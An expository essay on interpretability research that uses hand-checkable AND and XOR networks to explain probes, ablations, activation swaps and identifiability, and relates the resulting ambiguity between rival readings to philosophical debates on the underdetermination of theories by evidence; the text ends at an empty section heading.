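# Underdetermination and the meaning of neural networks' internal representations

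## What interpretability researchers observe and what they infer

Interpretability research is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training automatically adjusts those numbers until the outputs suit a task. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network uses to do the task, so researchers have to examine the network to find them. They then make claims such as "this unit detects curves" or "this part keeps track of whether the subject of the sentence is plural". A *reading* of a network is a claim that a particular part of it has a particular role or meaning.

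Readings are small scientific theories, so they can be underdetermined, meaning that the evidence supports two or more incompatible readings equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that theories could remain underdetermined even if all possible observations were in. Anyone who has a neural network's files can look up every number in the network, run it on the same input a million times and change any part at will, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Whether this access removes the problem depends on what the evidence consists of and what people conclude from it.

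### A network small enough to work by hand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The network computes the logical operation AND, so it should answer True when both inputs are true and False otherwise. Write 1 for a true input and 0 for a false one. The hidden units are weighted sums of the inputs:

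h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1, and the network answers True if that number is above zero.

Training sets the fixed multipliers (0.45, 0.05 and so on), called *weights*, and the constant −1. The values of h₁ and h₂ are *activations*, numbers that the network computes internally and that vary with the input. Units at the same stage of the computation form a *layer*. A *forward pass* is one run of the computation from inputs to output, and only four are possible here.

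| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | False |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |

A large language model may have billions of weights, but the same vocabulary applies. The model also applies nonlinear steps between its layers, without which the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. A layer can have thousands of units, so it helps to picture its activations as a point in *activation space*, which has one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of units.

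### Watching and intervening

The weakest evidence is behaviour, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. For the AND network, the complete behavioural record is the last column of the table, which doesn't show how the network computes its answers. It could store the two inputs and check that both are true, or count the true inputs and check whether the count is two, and the outputs would be the same. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers often look inside networks because many algorithms could produce the same behaviour. They also think the field undervalues behavioural evidence, since patterns of failure and odd results in edge cases can favour one algorithm over another. That is fair for large networks, which make mistakes, but the AND network makes none.

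The activations recorded in the table show that h₁ is at least 0.45 whenever the first input is true and at most 0.05 whenever it is false, so it is natural to say that h₁ detects the first input. Early researchers worked this way. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, recounts how the 1986 paper that popularised the standard training method labelled, weight by weight, the rules its networks encoded. This is not possible in large networks, so researchers train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some property from a network's activations. Here, a probe for the first input needs only one rule: answer "true" if h₁ is above 0.25.

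A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain certain information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit that copies the first input exactly and gives it a weight of zero in the output. A probe could read the first input perfectly from that unit, even though the unit has no effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes decodable information from information that later computations use, and describes the same gap in neuroscience. The category of an object someone is looking at can be decoded from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

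To learn what a network uses, researchers perform *interventions*, in which they set some activations to chosen values and observe what the rest of the network then does. The crudest version is *ablation*, which removes a component, often by setting it to zero. Setting h₁ to zero in the AND network keeps the output from rising above 0.55 − 1 = −0.45, so the answer is always False. Mueller and colleagues describe the usual measure, the *indirect effect*, which is the output on a normal run minus the output on the altered one. For the input (1, 1), the indirect effect is 0.05 − (−0.45) = 0.50, so h₁ affects the output.

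But ablating h₂ also makes the answer always False. The two damaged networks give identical answers, so you can't tell from the answers which unit carries which input. Hu and colleagues call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role. Ablations are also hard to interpret because the rest of the system reacts to them. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song area of the brain disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to the same area disrupts it only temporarily. Language models can also partly compensate when a researcher removes a component, so the measured effect depends partly on how everything downstream responds.

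Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrate it with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive new ways of getting around the model's safeguards. The top rung concerns single cases, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. An answer holds for that one run, and extending it to others requires a further model of the system.

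### Swapping activations between inputs

Zero is an arbitrary value that the network may never produce in normal use. A more informative intervention uses values from another input. The researcher runs the network on a *source* input and records some activations, then runs it on a *base* input, overwrites the matching activations with the recorded ones and lets the forward pass finish. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention* or activation patching. If copying an activation from a sentence about the Colosseum into one about the Eiffel Tower changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carries something relevant to the city.

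Swaps can test a reading of a network when there is a definite algorithm to compare the network with. One such algorithm stores the first input as v₁ and the second as v₂, then answers "v₁ and v₂". The reading to be tested is that h₁ plays the role of v₁ and h₂ the role of v₂. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), swapping the first variable in the algorithm makes v₁ true. Since v₂ is already true, the algorithm answers True. The same swap in the network changes h₁ to 0.45 and leaves h₂ at 0.50, so the output is −0.05 and the answer is False. The reading therefore fails the test, even though the network computes AND correctly on every input.

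*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, there are 32 swaps. Geiger and colleagues report that six fail, for a score of 81.25%. All six are among the eight swaps on which the algorithm answers True, so the network agrees with it on only two of those eight. A network that always answered False would score 75%. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal treatment of the method, points out that the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy when every swap uses the same input as base and source. The AND network is correct on all of those swaps and fails only on some that mix values from different inputs.

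One further training step to make the swaps give the correct answers changes the weights slightly (0.45 becomes 0.5012, for example) and raises the score to 100%. The swap that gave −0.05 now gives about 0.13. All four ordinary answers stay the same, so no behavioural test could distinguish the network before this step from the network after it, although a swap can.

The score also depends on how the researcher pairs the network with the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second AND network, whose weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so that h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8. If the researcher runs the network on the base input (0, 1) and copies in h₁ from (1, 1), the output is −0.26, which is False, but the algorithm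 gives True. Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees before the swap recovers exactly x₁ and x₂, which the network had spread over both units. If the researcher swaps the first of these coordinates and rotates forward again, the output is 0.08, which is True. Every other swap in these coordinates also matches the algorithm.

An *alignment map* is a function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The term comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which requires the map to be reversible so that researchers can translate edited values back into activations. A rotation is a very simple alignment map, but the idea of translation alone doesn't rule out more complex ones.

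In large networks, researchers usually begin by looking for a smaller piece, such as a circuit or a feature. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour, and the basic test is whether it gives the same outputs as the whole network when run alone. A *feature* is a unit, often a direction in activation space, that researchers take to represent one property or concept. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, are models that rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned list. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to a full explanation. Researchers can find a circuit and then work out what it computes, or propose an algorithm and then search the network for it. Either way, the explanation must include both the algorithm and its location in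 the network.

### Three questions about one state

The question "What does this state mean?" can be about the function the network computes, the algorithm it uses, or the world. For the AND network, the function is the table that maps inputs to answers. The algorithm is the steps that lead from the inputs to the answers, along with any intermediate variables, such as two stored inputs or a count.

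To see what h₁ might represent in the world, suppose the network is in a car, where its first input comes from a door sensor, its second comes from a seat-belt buckle, and its output releases the brake. Then h₁ might represent that the door is shut, or that the sensor's contacts are touching, which is usually but not always the same thing. If the network is moved to a greenhouse and wired to a thermometer and a timer instead, its weights stay the same and swaps inside it give the same results, but nobody would now say that h₁ is about a door.

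Part of this division is familiar from cognitive science, where the vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example of a claim about a language model at each level. The first is that the model completes sentences grammatically. The second is that it finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural and picks the verb to match. The third is that particular neurons encode the subject's number. Marr's implementation level corresponds to the "where" of a reading. What the states represent is a separate issue, so Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats algorithmic and representational interpretability as two projects. In Chalmers's sense, a representation stands for something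 else, as the numeral "2" stands for a number.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that machine learning engineers use "representation" more loosely than philosophers do, usually for any internal encoding that a model can use. They find nothing wrong with that for engineering purposes. Philosophers require more because a state can correlate with many things at once. An activation that appears whenever a dog is in view also appears with certain patterns of reflected light, and occasionally with a horse in bad lighting. Correlation alone does not determine which of these the activation represents, so it does not settle whether the response to the horse is an error or a correct detection of something broader than dogs.

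Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal state, from its *content*, which is what the state represents. On a map, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the terrain. The word "feature" can refer to either. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from well-known interpretability papers in which features are things inside the network, joined by weights, and others in which they are things in the picture, such as a dog's head. The distinction matters because a researcher can locate a vehicle precisely, confirm that it drives the output by swapping in a different state, and still be wrong about what it represents.

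### Two readings of the same numbers

The retrained AND network, which scores 100%, has a second reading. The total that its hidden units send to the output is 0 when neither input is true, 0.56 or 0.62 when one is, and 1.18 when both are. The total may therefore be a count of the true inputs, with the network answering True when the count reaches two. This reading also passes every test that swaps the total instead of the single units, because the network and the counting algorithm then both give the source's answer.

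It is unclear whether the two readings conflict. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour, simplify in the same way and differ over the algorithm or its location. These two readings are incompatible by that standard. But the network might store both inputs and then count them, in which case each reading describes one stage. The dispute is harmless in a network with four possible inputs. It is less so in a language model when, on one reading, a state tracks whether a statement is true and, on another, it tracks whether people commonly assert it.

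Méloux and colleagues borrow the term *identifiability* from statistics to mean that exactly one candidate explanation satisfies a stated set of tests. Without identifiability, researchers could know every weight, every activation and the outcome of every swap, and still be left with two interpretations that cannot both be true. The question is whether this happens in trained networks and, if it does, what researchers could still justifiably conclude.

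## The underdetermination of theories by evidence

Philosophers of science have long asked how far evidence can decide between theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. A receipt would show which the shopper bought, so this underdetermination is *transient*, meaning it holds only for the evidence so far.

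Quine made a stronger claim in a 1970 passage, which Newton-Smith quotes in *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data* (Newton-Smith and Lukes, 1978). Quine imagines a complete list of observable events, past and future, including those nobody was present to see. Even given such a list, he writes, physical theories could be "logically incompatible and empirically equivalent". Theories are *empirically equivalent* if they make the same predictions about everything observable. The choice between two such theories would be *permanently* underdetermined, because no possible observation could favour either.

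Newton-Smith distinguishes the claim that evidence can underdetermine a theory from the claim that it underdetermines every theory. Quine made the second claim, and Newton-Smith doubts that he had a non-circular argument for it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that Quine's account of the evidence left out what experiments would have shown if someone had performed them. Two theories that disagree only about experiments nobody ever runs are empirically equivalent by Quine's standard but not by Putnam's.

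### Curves through points

The simplest argument for underdetermination is a piece of algebra. Suppose someone measures the water in a tank and finds 1 litre at the start, 3 litres after one minute and 5 litres after two. The line f(x) = 2x + 1 passes through all three points. So does

g(x) = 2x + 1 + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any number c, because the added product is zero when x is 0, 1 or 2. After three minutes the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The line therefore predicts 7 litres, while the curve with c = 1 predicts 13. Anyone who wants a curve that predicts 100 litres can set c to 15.5.

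The general proof works the same way. Let f pass through n points (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and let

w(x) = (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ).

At each measured xᵢ one of the factors of w(x) is zero, so f(xᵢ) + c·w(xᵢ) = yᵢ whatever c is. Everywhere else w(x) is not zero, so each value of c gives a different curve, and there are infinitely many. For any new point x\* and any value y\*, setting c = (y\* − f(x\*)) / w(x\*) gives a curve that fits all the old data and predicts y\*. Adding more data still leaves infinitely many curves. If the tank turns out to hold 7 litres after three minutes, that eliminates every curve in the first family except the line, but multiplying w(x) by (x − 3) creates a new family that fits all four points.

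We can conclude little about real theories from this proof. Any two curves in a family disagree at every unmeasured point, so one more measurement will refute at least one of them. The curves are not empirically equivalent, and a complete set of exact measurements would leave only one function. The proof therefore concerns transient underdetermination, even if rival curves remain after each new measurement.

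It also equates fitting the data with being supported by them. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, traces much of the case for underdetermination to this mistake. If evidence equally supported every theory that entails it, adding an arbitrary claim to a theory would not weaken its support, since the enlarged theory entails the same evidence. Scientists require more than entailment. Someone who knows that a tap has been filling the tank steadily will not take the prediction of 100 litres seriously.

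You might say that the line wins because it is simpler. Newton-Smith replies that simplicity makes a theory more likeable but not more likely to be true. Norton's view is that an appeal to simplicity is usually a blunt way of bringing in facts about the case, such as the steady tap. That seems right for the tank, but it moves the question to the tap, which someone may have turned up when nobody was looking. (Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour word "grue" raises a related problem about which patterns to extend.)

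### What a failed prediction leaves open

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction from it, they also need *auxiliary assumptions* about such things as the instruments and the surrounding conditions. If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A together entail an observation O, and O does not occur, then H and A cannot both be true, but logic doesn't settle which of them is false.

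Duhem's best-known example is an experiment by the physicist Léon Foucault on the speed of light. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, and many people thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem pointed out that the particle theory's prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, so physicists could have kept the theory by changing those assumptions.

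Astronomers have faced the same choice. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to discover Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they tried the same strategy and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. In 1846 nobody could have determined by logic alone that the strategy would succeed for Uranus and fail for Mercury.

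In the rotated AND network from the previous section, for example, a swap produced the wrong answer even though the proposed algorithm was correct. The mistake was assuming that each hidden unit stored one input.

Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to everything people believe. In a 1951 paper, he pictured beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. If you believe there are brick houses on Elm Street and then see none, you can give up that belief, decide you are on another street, or, in an extreme case, conclude that you are hallucinating. Quine thought people could keep any belief "come what may" if they changed enough of their other beliefs, and that even the laws of logic were open to revision.

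The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this is true only as a description of what people *can* do. He saw no argument for the alarming claim that keeping any belief is always *reasonable*. Quine's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that standards of reasonable revision are themselves beliefs in the web, so they are also open to revision and cannot serve as a neutral test. Still, this doesn't give anyone a reason to revise them in a particular case.

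Duhem's logic also doesn't imply that all the assumptions are equally to blame. Norton cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon's result that a failed prediction can refute H and A taken together while making each of them more probable. Suppose that H and A each have a probability of 0.3, that the probability of both being true is 0.1, and that the prediction fails whenever exactly one of them is true and succeeds otherwise. The probability that exactly one is true is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so after the failure H has a probability of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and so does A. A scientist who assigns probabilities in this way can work out how a failure affects each assumption separately, but people can disagree about what those probabilities should be.

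Duhem also raised a separate worry. Even if physicists had known that Foucault's result refuted the particle theory itself, this would not have proved that light is a wave, because light might have been something nobody had yet imagined. Physicists in the twentieth century confirmed this possibility when they concluded that light behaves in some ways like a wave and in others like a stream of particles.

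Philosophers now distinguish *holist* underdetermination, where the evidence doesn't settle which assumption to blame for a failed prediction, from *contrastive* underdetermination, where several theories fit the same evidence. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. A scientist may know which assumption failed and still have several theories left, or have only one theory left and not know what to change when it fails. Either problem can be transient or permanent. *Underdetermination in Science*, a survey of the debate, gives cholera as a contrastive case. Before scientists discovered the bacterium that causes it, the evidence did not settle whether the disease was contagious, hereditary or caused by inhaling decaying matter.

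### Theories that no observation can separate

The standard example of permanent underdetermination comes from Bas van Fraassen's 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. Newton believed in absolute space, so for him there was a fact about whether the universe as a whole was at rest or moving. Given any history of the universe that obeys Newton's laws, we can construct a second history by adding the same constant velocity v to every body. A body at position x(t) in the first history is at x(t) + vt in the second.

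The distance between any two bodies stays the same, because vt cancels when one position is subtracted from the other. Every acceleration also stays the same, because adding a constant velocity doesn't change it. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation relate accelerations to masses and distances, so the new history obeys them too. Anyone living in it would see what they would have seen in the old one. Each of the infinitely many choices of v gives a theory that contradicts the others about absolute motion but agrees with them about everything observable.

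These theories may not be serious rivals. A physicist can keep Newton's laws and drop the claim about absolute velocity, as physicists have done. Norton calls absolute rest a physically superfluous structure, because it plays no part in deriving any prediction and no evidence favours one value of v over another.

Quine's *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) discusses a pair of theories that are even more alike. One is a physical theory, and the other is the same theory with the words "electron" and "molecule" swapped throughout. The statement that a molecule of water contains ten electrons becomes the statement that an electron of water contains ten molecules. Taken at face value, the two theories contradict each other. But neither word appears in reports of observations, so the theories are empirically equivalent.

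Quine held that swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory only gives the same theory in different words. Adeel (2015) sets out his test in *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination*. Two formulations express the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and the terms of one can be reinterpreted to make it logically equivalent to the other. In the electron and molecule example, swapping the words back does this. A real case of permanent underdetermination therefore requires that no such reinterpretation exists, which is hard to show.

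In the same paper, Quine weakened his thesis. He argued that if a theory has only finitely many observable consequences, one can join them and call the result a theory. Every empirically equivalent theory would entail this one, so none could contradict it. He used a theorem in logic to extend the argument to infinitely many consequences, and concluded that his general thesis was "surely untenable". He kept a claim about human limits, that theories in practice contain material beyond their observable consequences and scientists may never find the reinterpretation that would reconcile two of them. Adeel argues that Quine misread the theorem and gave up more than he had to.

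Newton-Smith offers a pair of theories whose difference is harder to dismiss as one of wording, because they differ on how many times each event happens. In one, time is a line and history repeats itself exactly, forever. In the other, time is a circle and each event happens once. Nobody could tell which is true by remembering earlier cycles, because memories would repeat exactly too. Newton-Smith thinks that neither theory is simpler.

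### From equivalent rivals to the limits of knowledge

Such examples matter because they support an argument about how much anyone can know. It has three premises:

1. Every theory has an incompatible rival that is empirically equivalent to it.
2. Any possible evidence supports empirically equivalent theories equally well.
3. Nobody should believe a theory if the evidence supports an incompatible rival equally well.

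If all three are true, nobody should believe what any theory implies about things we can't observe. In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue against the first two.

They dispute the claim that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival. They argue that a judgment of empirical equivalence can later be overturned, because what counts as observable depends on the instruments available. Norton mentions two theories of heat. One described how heat behaves without saying what it consists of, and the other explained it as the motion of molecules. The differences between the two theories could once have seemed unobservable, but physicists later found cases in which they could observe them.

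Auxiliary assumptions change as well, and new ones can give an old theory new predictions. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled at a fixed speed through a motionless medium, the ether. If that had been true, optical experiments could have revealed motion relative to the ether, and the results might have supported one value of v in van Fraassen's example over the others. Physicists found no such motion, but they could not have worked out in advance, from Newton's laws alone, what optics would make measurable.

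One reply is to apply the notion of equivalence to whole systems of belief, including all their auxiliary assumptions, so that no assumptions outside the system can change the verdict. But then the argument no longer directly concerns the theories scientists care about, and the philosopher Samir Okasha thinks much of the interest of underdetermination lies in the possibility that it affects theories scientists actually accept. Another reply is to grant that each verdict of equivalence is temporary but point out that the argument needs only *some* equivalent rival at any given time, not always the same one. This is a good reply to Laudan and Leplin, but someone still has to show that there will always be such a rival.

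André Kukla proposed a way to construct an empirically equivalent rival to any theory T. The rival says that all of T's observable consequences are true but T itself is false. Laudan and Leplin object that such a rival is parasitic, since it can make predictions only by borrowing them from T. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on underdetermination, adds that this is only a new form of Descartes's deceiving demon. If such a rival undermines belief in electrons, it also undermines belief in tables, so it reveals no special problem with scientific theories.

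Laudan and Leplin also attack the claim of equal support, and this objection applies even if equivalent rivals always exist. They argue that evidence can support a theory without being one of its predictions. Their main example, described in Singh's *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (2022), is the theory of continental drift. The theory entails both that the climate of every region has changed and that old magnetic rocks line up differently with the earth's magnetic pole than they once did. Measurements of the rocks support the theory, and through it they support the claim about climate, although that claim alone entails nothing about magnetism. Similarly, independent evidence for a broader theory might support only one of two equivalent theories, because only that one follows from the broader theory.

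Conversely, a true prediction may provide no support. Laudan and Leplin imagine the hypothesis that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. A thousand boys read scripture regularly from the age of seven, and by sixteen all of them have reached puberty, as the hypothesis predicts. This result doesn't support the hypothesis, because the boys would have reached puberty anyway.

John Earman replies, in *Underdetermination, Realism, and Reason* (1993), that one cannot judge how serious the problem is without saying how evidence is supposed to support theories. He uses the Bayesian approach, on which people assign probabilities to theories and update them by a fixed rule. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and evidence E, the rule is

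P(T₁|E) / P(T₂|E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E|T₁) / P(E|T₂)].

If each possible observation has the same probability under T₁ as under T₂, the last factor is always 1, so evidence never changes the ratio of the theories' probabilities. Someone who starts out thinking T₁ four times as probable as T₂ will still think so after a million observations. Any preference between the theories therefore comes from their prior probabilities.

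Both sides can be right about this, because they mean different things by equivalence. Two theories may entail the same observations without making every observation equally probable. If a broader theory supports T₁ but not T₂, evidence for the broader theory is more probable given T₁ than given T₂, so it raises the probability of T₁ relative to T₂. Laudan and Leplin's examples, which are of this kind, show that theories can entail the same observations without being equally supported, but they don't address theories that also assign the same probability to every observation.

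Earman thinks physics contains real examples of underdetermination. Replacing Newton's gravitational field with curvature in space and time changes no predicted motion. General relativity also permits universes whose overall shapes differ in ways that no observer could detect, even one who lived forever. Earman suggests that "only a lack of imagination on our part" may keep people from finding such cases everywhere. He concludes that theories about unobservable things face more of a problem than predictions about things nobody has yet observed. In *Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability*, Douven and Horsten (1998) reject his arguments for this conclusion and propose changes to his framework.

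Most philosophers are unwilling to generalise from a handful of cases in mathematical physics. Philip Kitcher's response is "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Norton doubts even these cases. To prove that two theories have identical observable consequences, someone has to show how to convert the structure of one into that of the other. If the proof is short enough for a journal article, the theories are probably so similar that they may be one theory in two forms. On this view, the best-documented examples are the least convincing, which weakens the inference from them to all theories. There could still be rivals whose equivalence is too difficult for anyone to prove.

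Van Fraassen offers a way to accept the argument's conclusion. On his view, science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. An equivalent rival doesn't threaten that aim, because if one of the two theories is empirically adequate, so is the other. Critics answer that the evidence so far doesn't guarantee empirical adequacy either, since future observations may contradict the theory. Van Fraassen accepts this, but he thinks people should take only the risks they need to take to use their theories, and believing in unobservable things is an additional risk. His critics see no reason to believe as little as possible when the evidence supports more.

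### Rivals nobody has thought of

Stanford thinks that the search for empirically equivalent rivals has distracted philosophers from a more ordinary danger, which is that some theory nobody has thought of may fit the existing evidence as well as the accepted one does. New evidence may eventually decide between the two, so the underdetermination is transient. But if there is always another such rival, the problem recurs whenever anyone has to decide what to believe.

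Stanford draws his evidence from the history of science. Aristotle's theory of motion gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to those of modern physics. Stanford argues that much of the evidence available at each stage also supported the later theories, which no one had yet imagined. He finds the same pattern in theories of biological inheritance. He infers from many such cases that scientists today are probably missing well-supported alternatives too.

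This argument doesn't depend on demons or swapped words, and it casts doubt even on theories that currently have no serious competitor. Stanford accepts that it is less certain than a proof. *Underdetermination in Science* questions why old cases should be a guide to new ones, given that later evidence resolved many of the best-known examples. Scientists in some fields may have considered most of the possibilities by now. That has to be judged field by field, and the historical record alone can't settle it.

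Stanford's rivals and the water tank curves all fit a finite body of evidence, and further observations could distinguish between them. Scientists can respond by collecting more data, searching harder for alternatives, or defending the assumptions that make some alternatives implausible. More data would not help with rivals that fit all possible observations. Scientists would have to show that the rivals are really one theory, find a reason other than observation to prefer one, or accept that they cannot answer the question. The AND network's four runs are a complete record of its behaviour, and they still fit both the storing and the counting algorithm.

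## How many explanations of one network pass the usual tests

A statistical model has *parameters*, unknown numbers that researchers try to estimate from data. Statisticians call the model *identifiable* if different parameter values always predict different probability distributions for the data. In symbols, P_θ = P_θ′ only when θ = θ′, where P_θ is the distribution when the parameters are θ. If a model is not identifiable, at least two parameter values predict the same distribution, and no amount of data can separate them.

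Suppose you can weigh a cat only while holding it. The scale shows your weight plus the cat's, with a small random error. With enough weighings, you can establish that the sum is, say, 75 kg, but not whether you and the cat weigh 70 and 5 kg or 69 and 6 kg, because both pairs would give the same readings. If you then step on the scale alone, you can work out both weights. Identifiability therefore depends on the kind of measurement. More data of the same kind won't fix a failure of identifiability, but a different measurement might, so the failure need not be permanent underdetermination in Quine's sense.

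For a neural network, the measurements are answers to questions such as "what would the output be if this activation were 0.45?" *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ over such questions, a set of explanations that the researcher is willing to consider, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The error of an explanation e is

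L(e) = the average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The task is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error, L. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this definition. The questions are swaps, D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and the accuracy is 1 − L. The first AND network failed 6 of its 32 swaps, so L was 0.1875. An explanation with a perfect score has L = 0, but another explanation might too, and a researcher who tests only one algorithm won't find this out.

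### Checking every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were so small that the researchers could check every candidate explanation. Each explanation was a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and the location of each gate in the network.

A search for circuits in one XOR network found 85 that computed the function perfectly when run alone. A second search, for what each circuit computes, found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret a circuit as a set of logic gates. That makes about 45,500 explanations of a network with four possible inputs.

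One circuit can have so many interpretations partly because someone has to decide which activations count as "true". For example, a unit that is high only when both inputs are true computes AND if high means true, but NAND ("not both") if low means true. Switching from one reading to the other also changes which gate the next unit is interpreted as computing.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for where the network might implement it. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings that passed every swap and had no superfluous parts. Neither strategy led to a single answer about what the network computes or where.

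These counts depend on what makes two explanations incompatible. Méloux and colleagues treat two circuits in different parts of the network as incompatible even if they contain the same gates. They also treat two interpretations as incompatible if they differ only in whether a high or low value means true, although these look much like Quine's theories with "electron" and "molecule" swapped. Under a stricter standard, some of the 45,500 explanations would count as the same, but it's hard to see how all of them could.

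Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several functions at once had fewer. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found that wider hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Training that encourages sparsity was only weakly related to whether a network had a unique explanation.

Language models are much larger than these toy networks but also learn far more tasks. These differences have opposite effects on the number of explanations, and we can't tell from experiments on toy networks which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also searched part of a network larger than the toy ones, trained to recognise digits, and still found 3,209 circuits.

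### Two readings of one XOR network

*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a commentary on this work, gives an XOR network that is easy to check by hand. It has three hidden units, whose activations are so close to 0 or 1 that we can round them. The unit h₁ is 1 when the first input is true, h₂ is 1 when the second is true, and h₃ is 1 when both are. The network answers True if

h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 0.5

is above zero.

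On one reading, the network computes a₁ = h₁ − h₃, which means "the first input but not the second", and a₂ = h₂ − h₃, which means "the second but not the first". It then outputs True if either holds, so its last step is an OR gate.

On another reading, the network computes b₁ = 1 − h₃, which means "not both", and b₂ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which means "at least one". It outputs True if both conditions hold, so its last step is an AND gate.

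| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | False |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | True |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | True |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | False |

Swaps don't help here. The network's output equals a₁ + a₂ − 0.5, which is above zero exactly when at least one of a₁ and a₂ is 1. It also equals b₁ + b₂ − 1.5, which is above zero exactly when b₁ and b₂ are both 1.

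For example, copying a₁ from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) makes a₁ and a₂ both 1, which never happens on a normal run. The output is 1.5, which counts as True and matches an OR gate. Copying b₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) makes b₁ and b₂ both 0. The output is −1.5, which counts as False and matches an AND gate. Each reading scores 100% on swaps of its own variables.

The readings differ in what they call the last gate and in what information the algorithm keeps in its intermediate variables. The variables a₁ and a₂ are both 0 whether none or two of the inputs are true, so an algorithm that uses them no longer distinguishes those cases, while one that uses b₁ and b₂ still does.

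*Paper Spotlight* concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective. That doesn't follow from the example, which shows only that these tests don't favour either reading; another test might. If each variable had to occupy a single unit, both readings would fail and a third would pass, in which the network stores the two inputs and whether both are true, then answers True if at least one input is true but not both. But the same requirement would have rejected the correct reading of the rotated AND network, because that network spread each input over two units.

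### Rival circuits in language models

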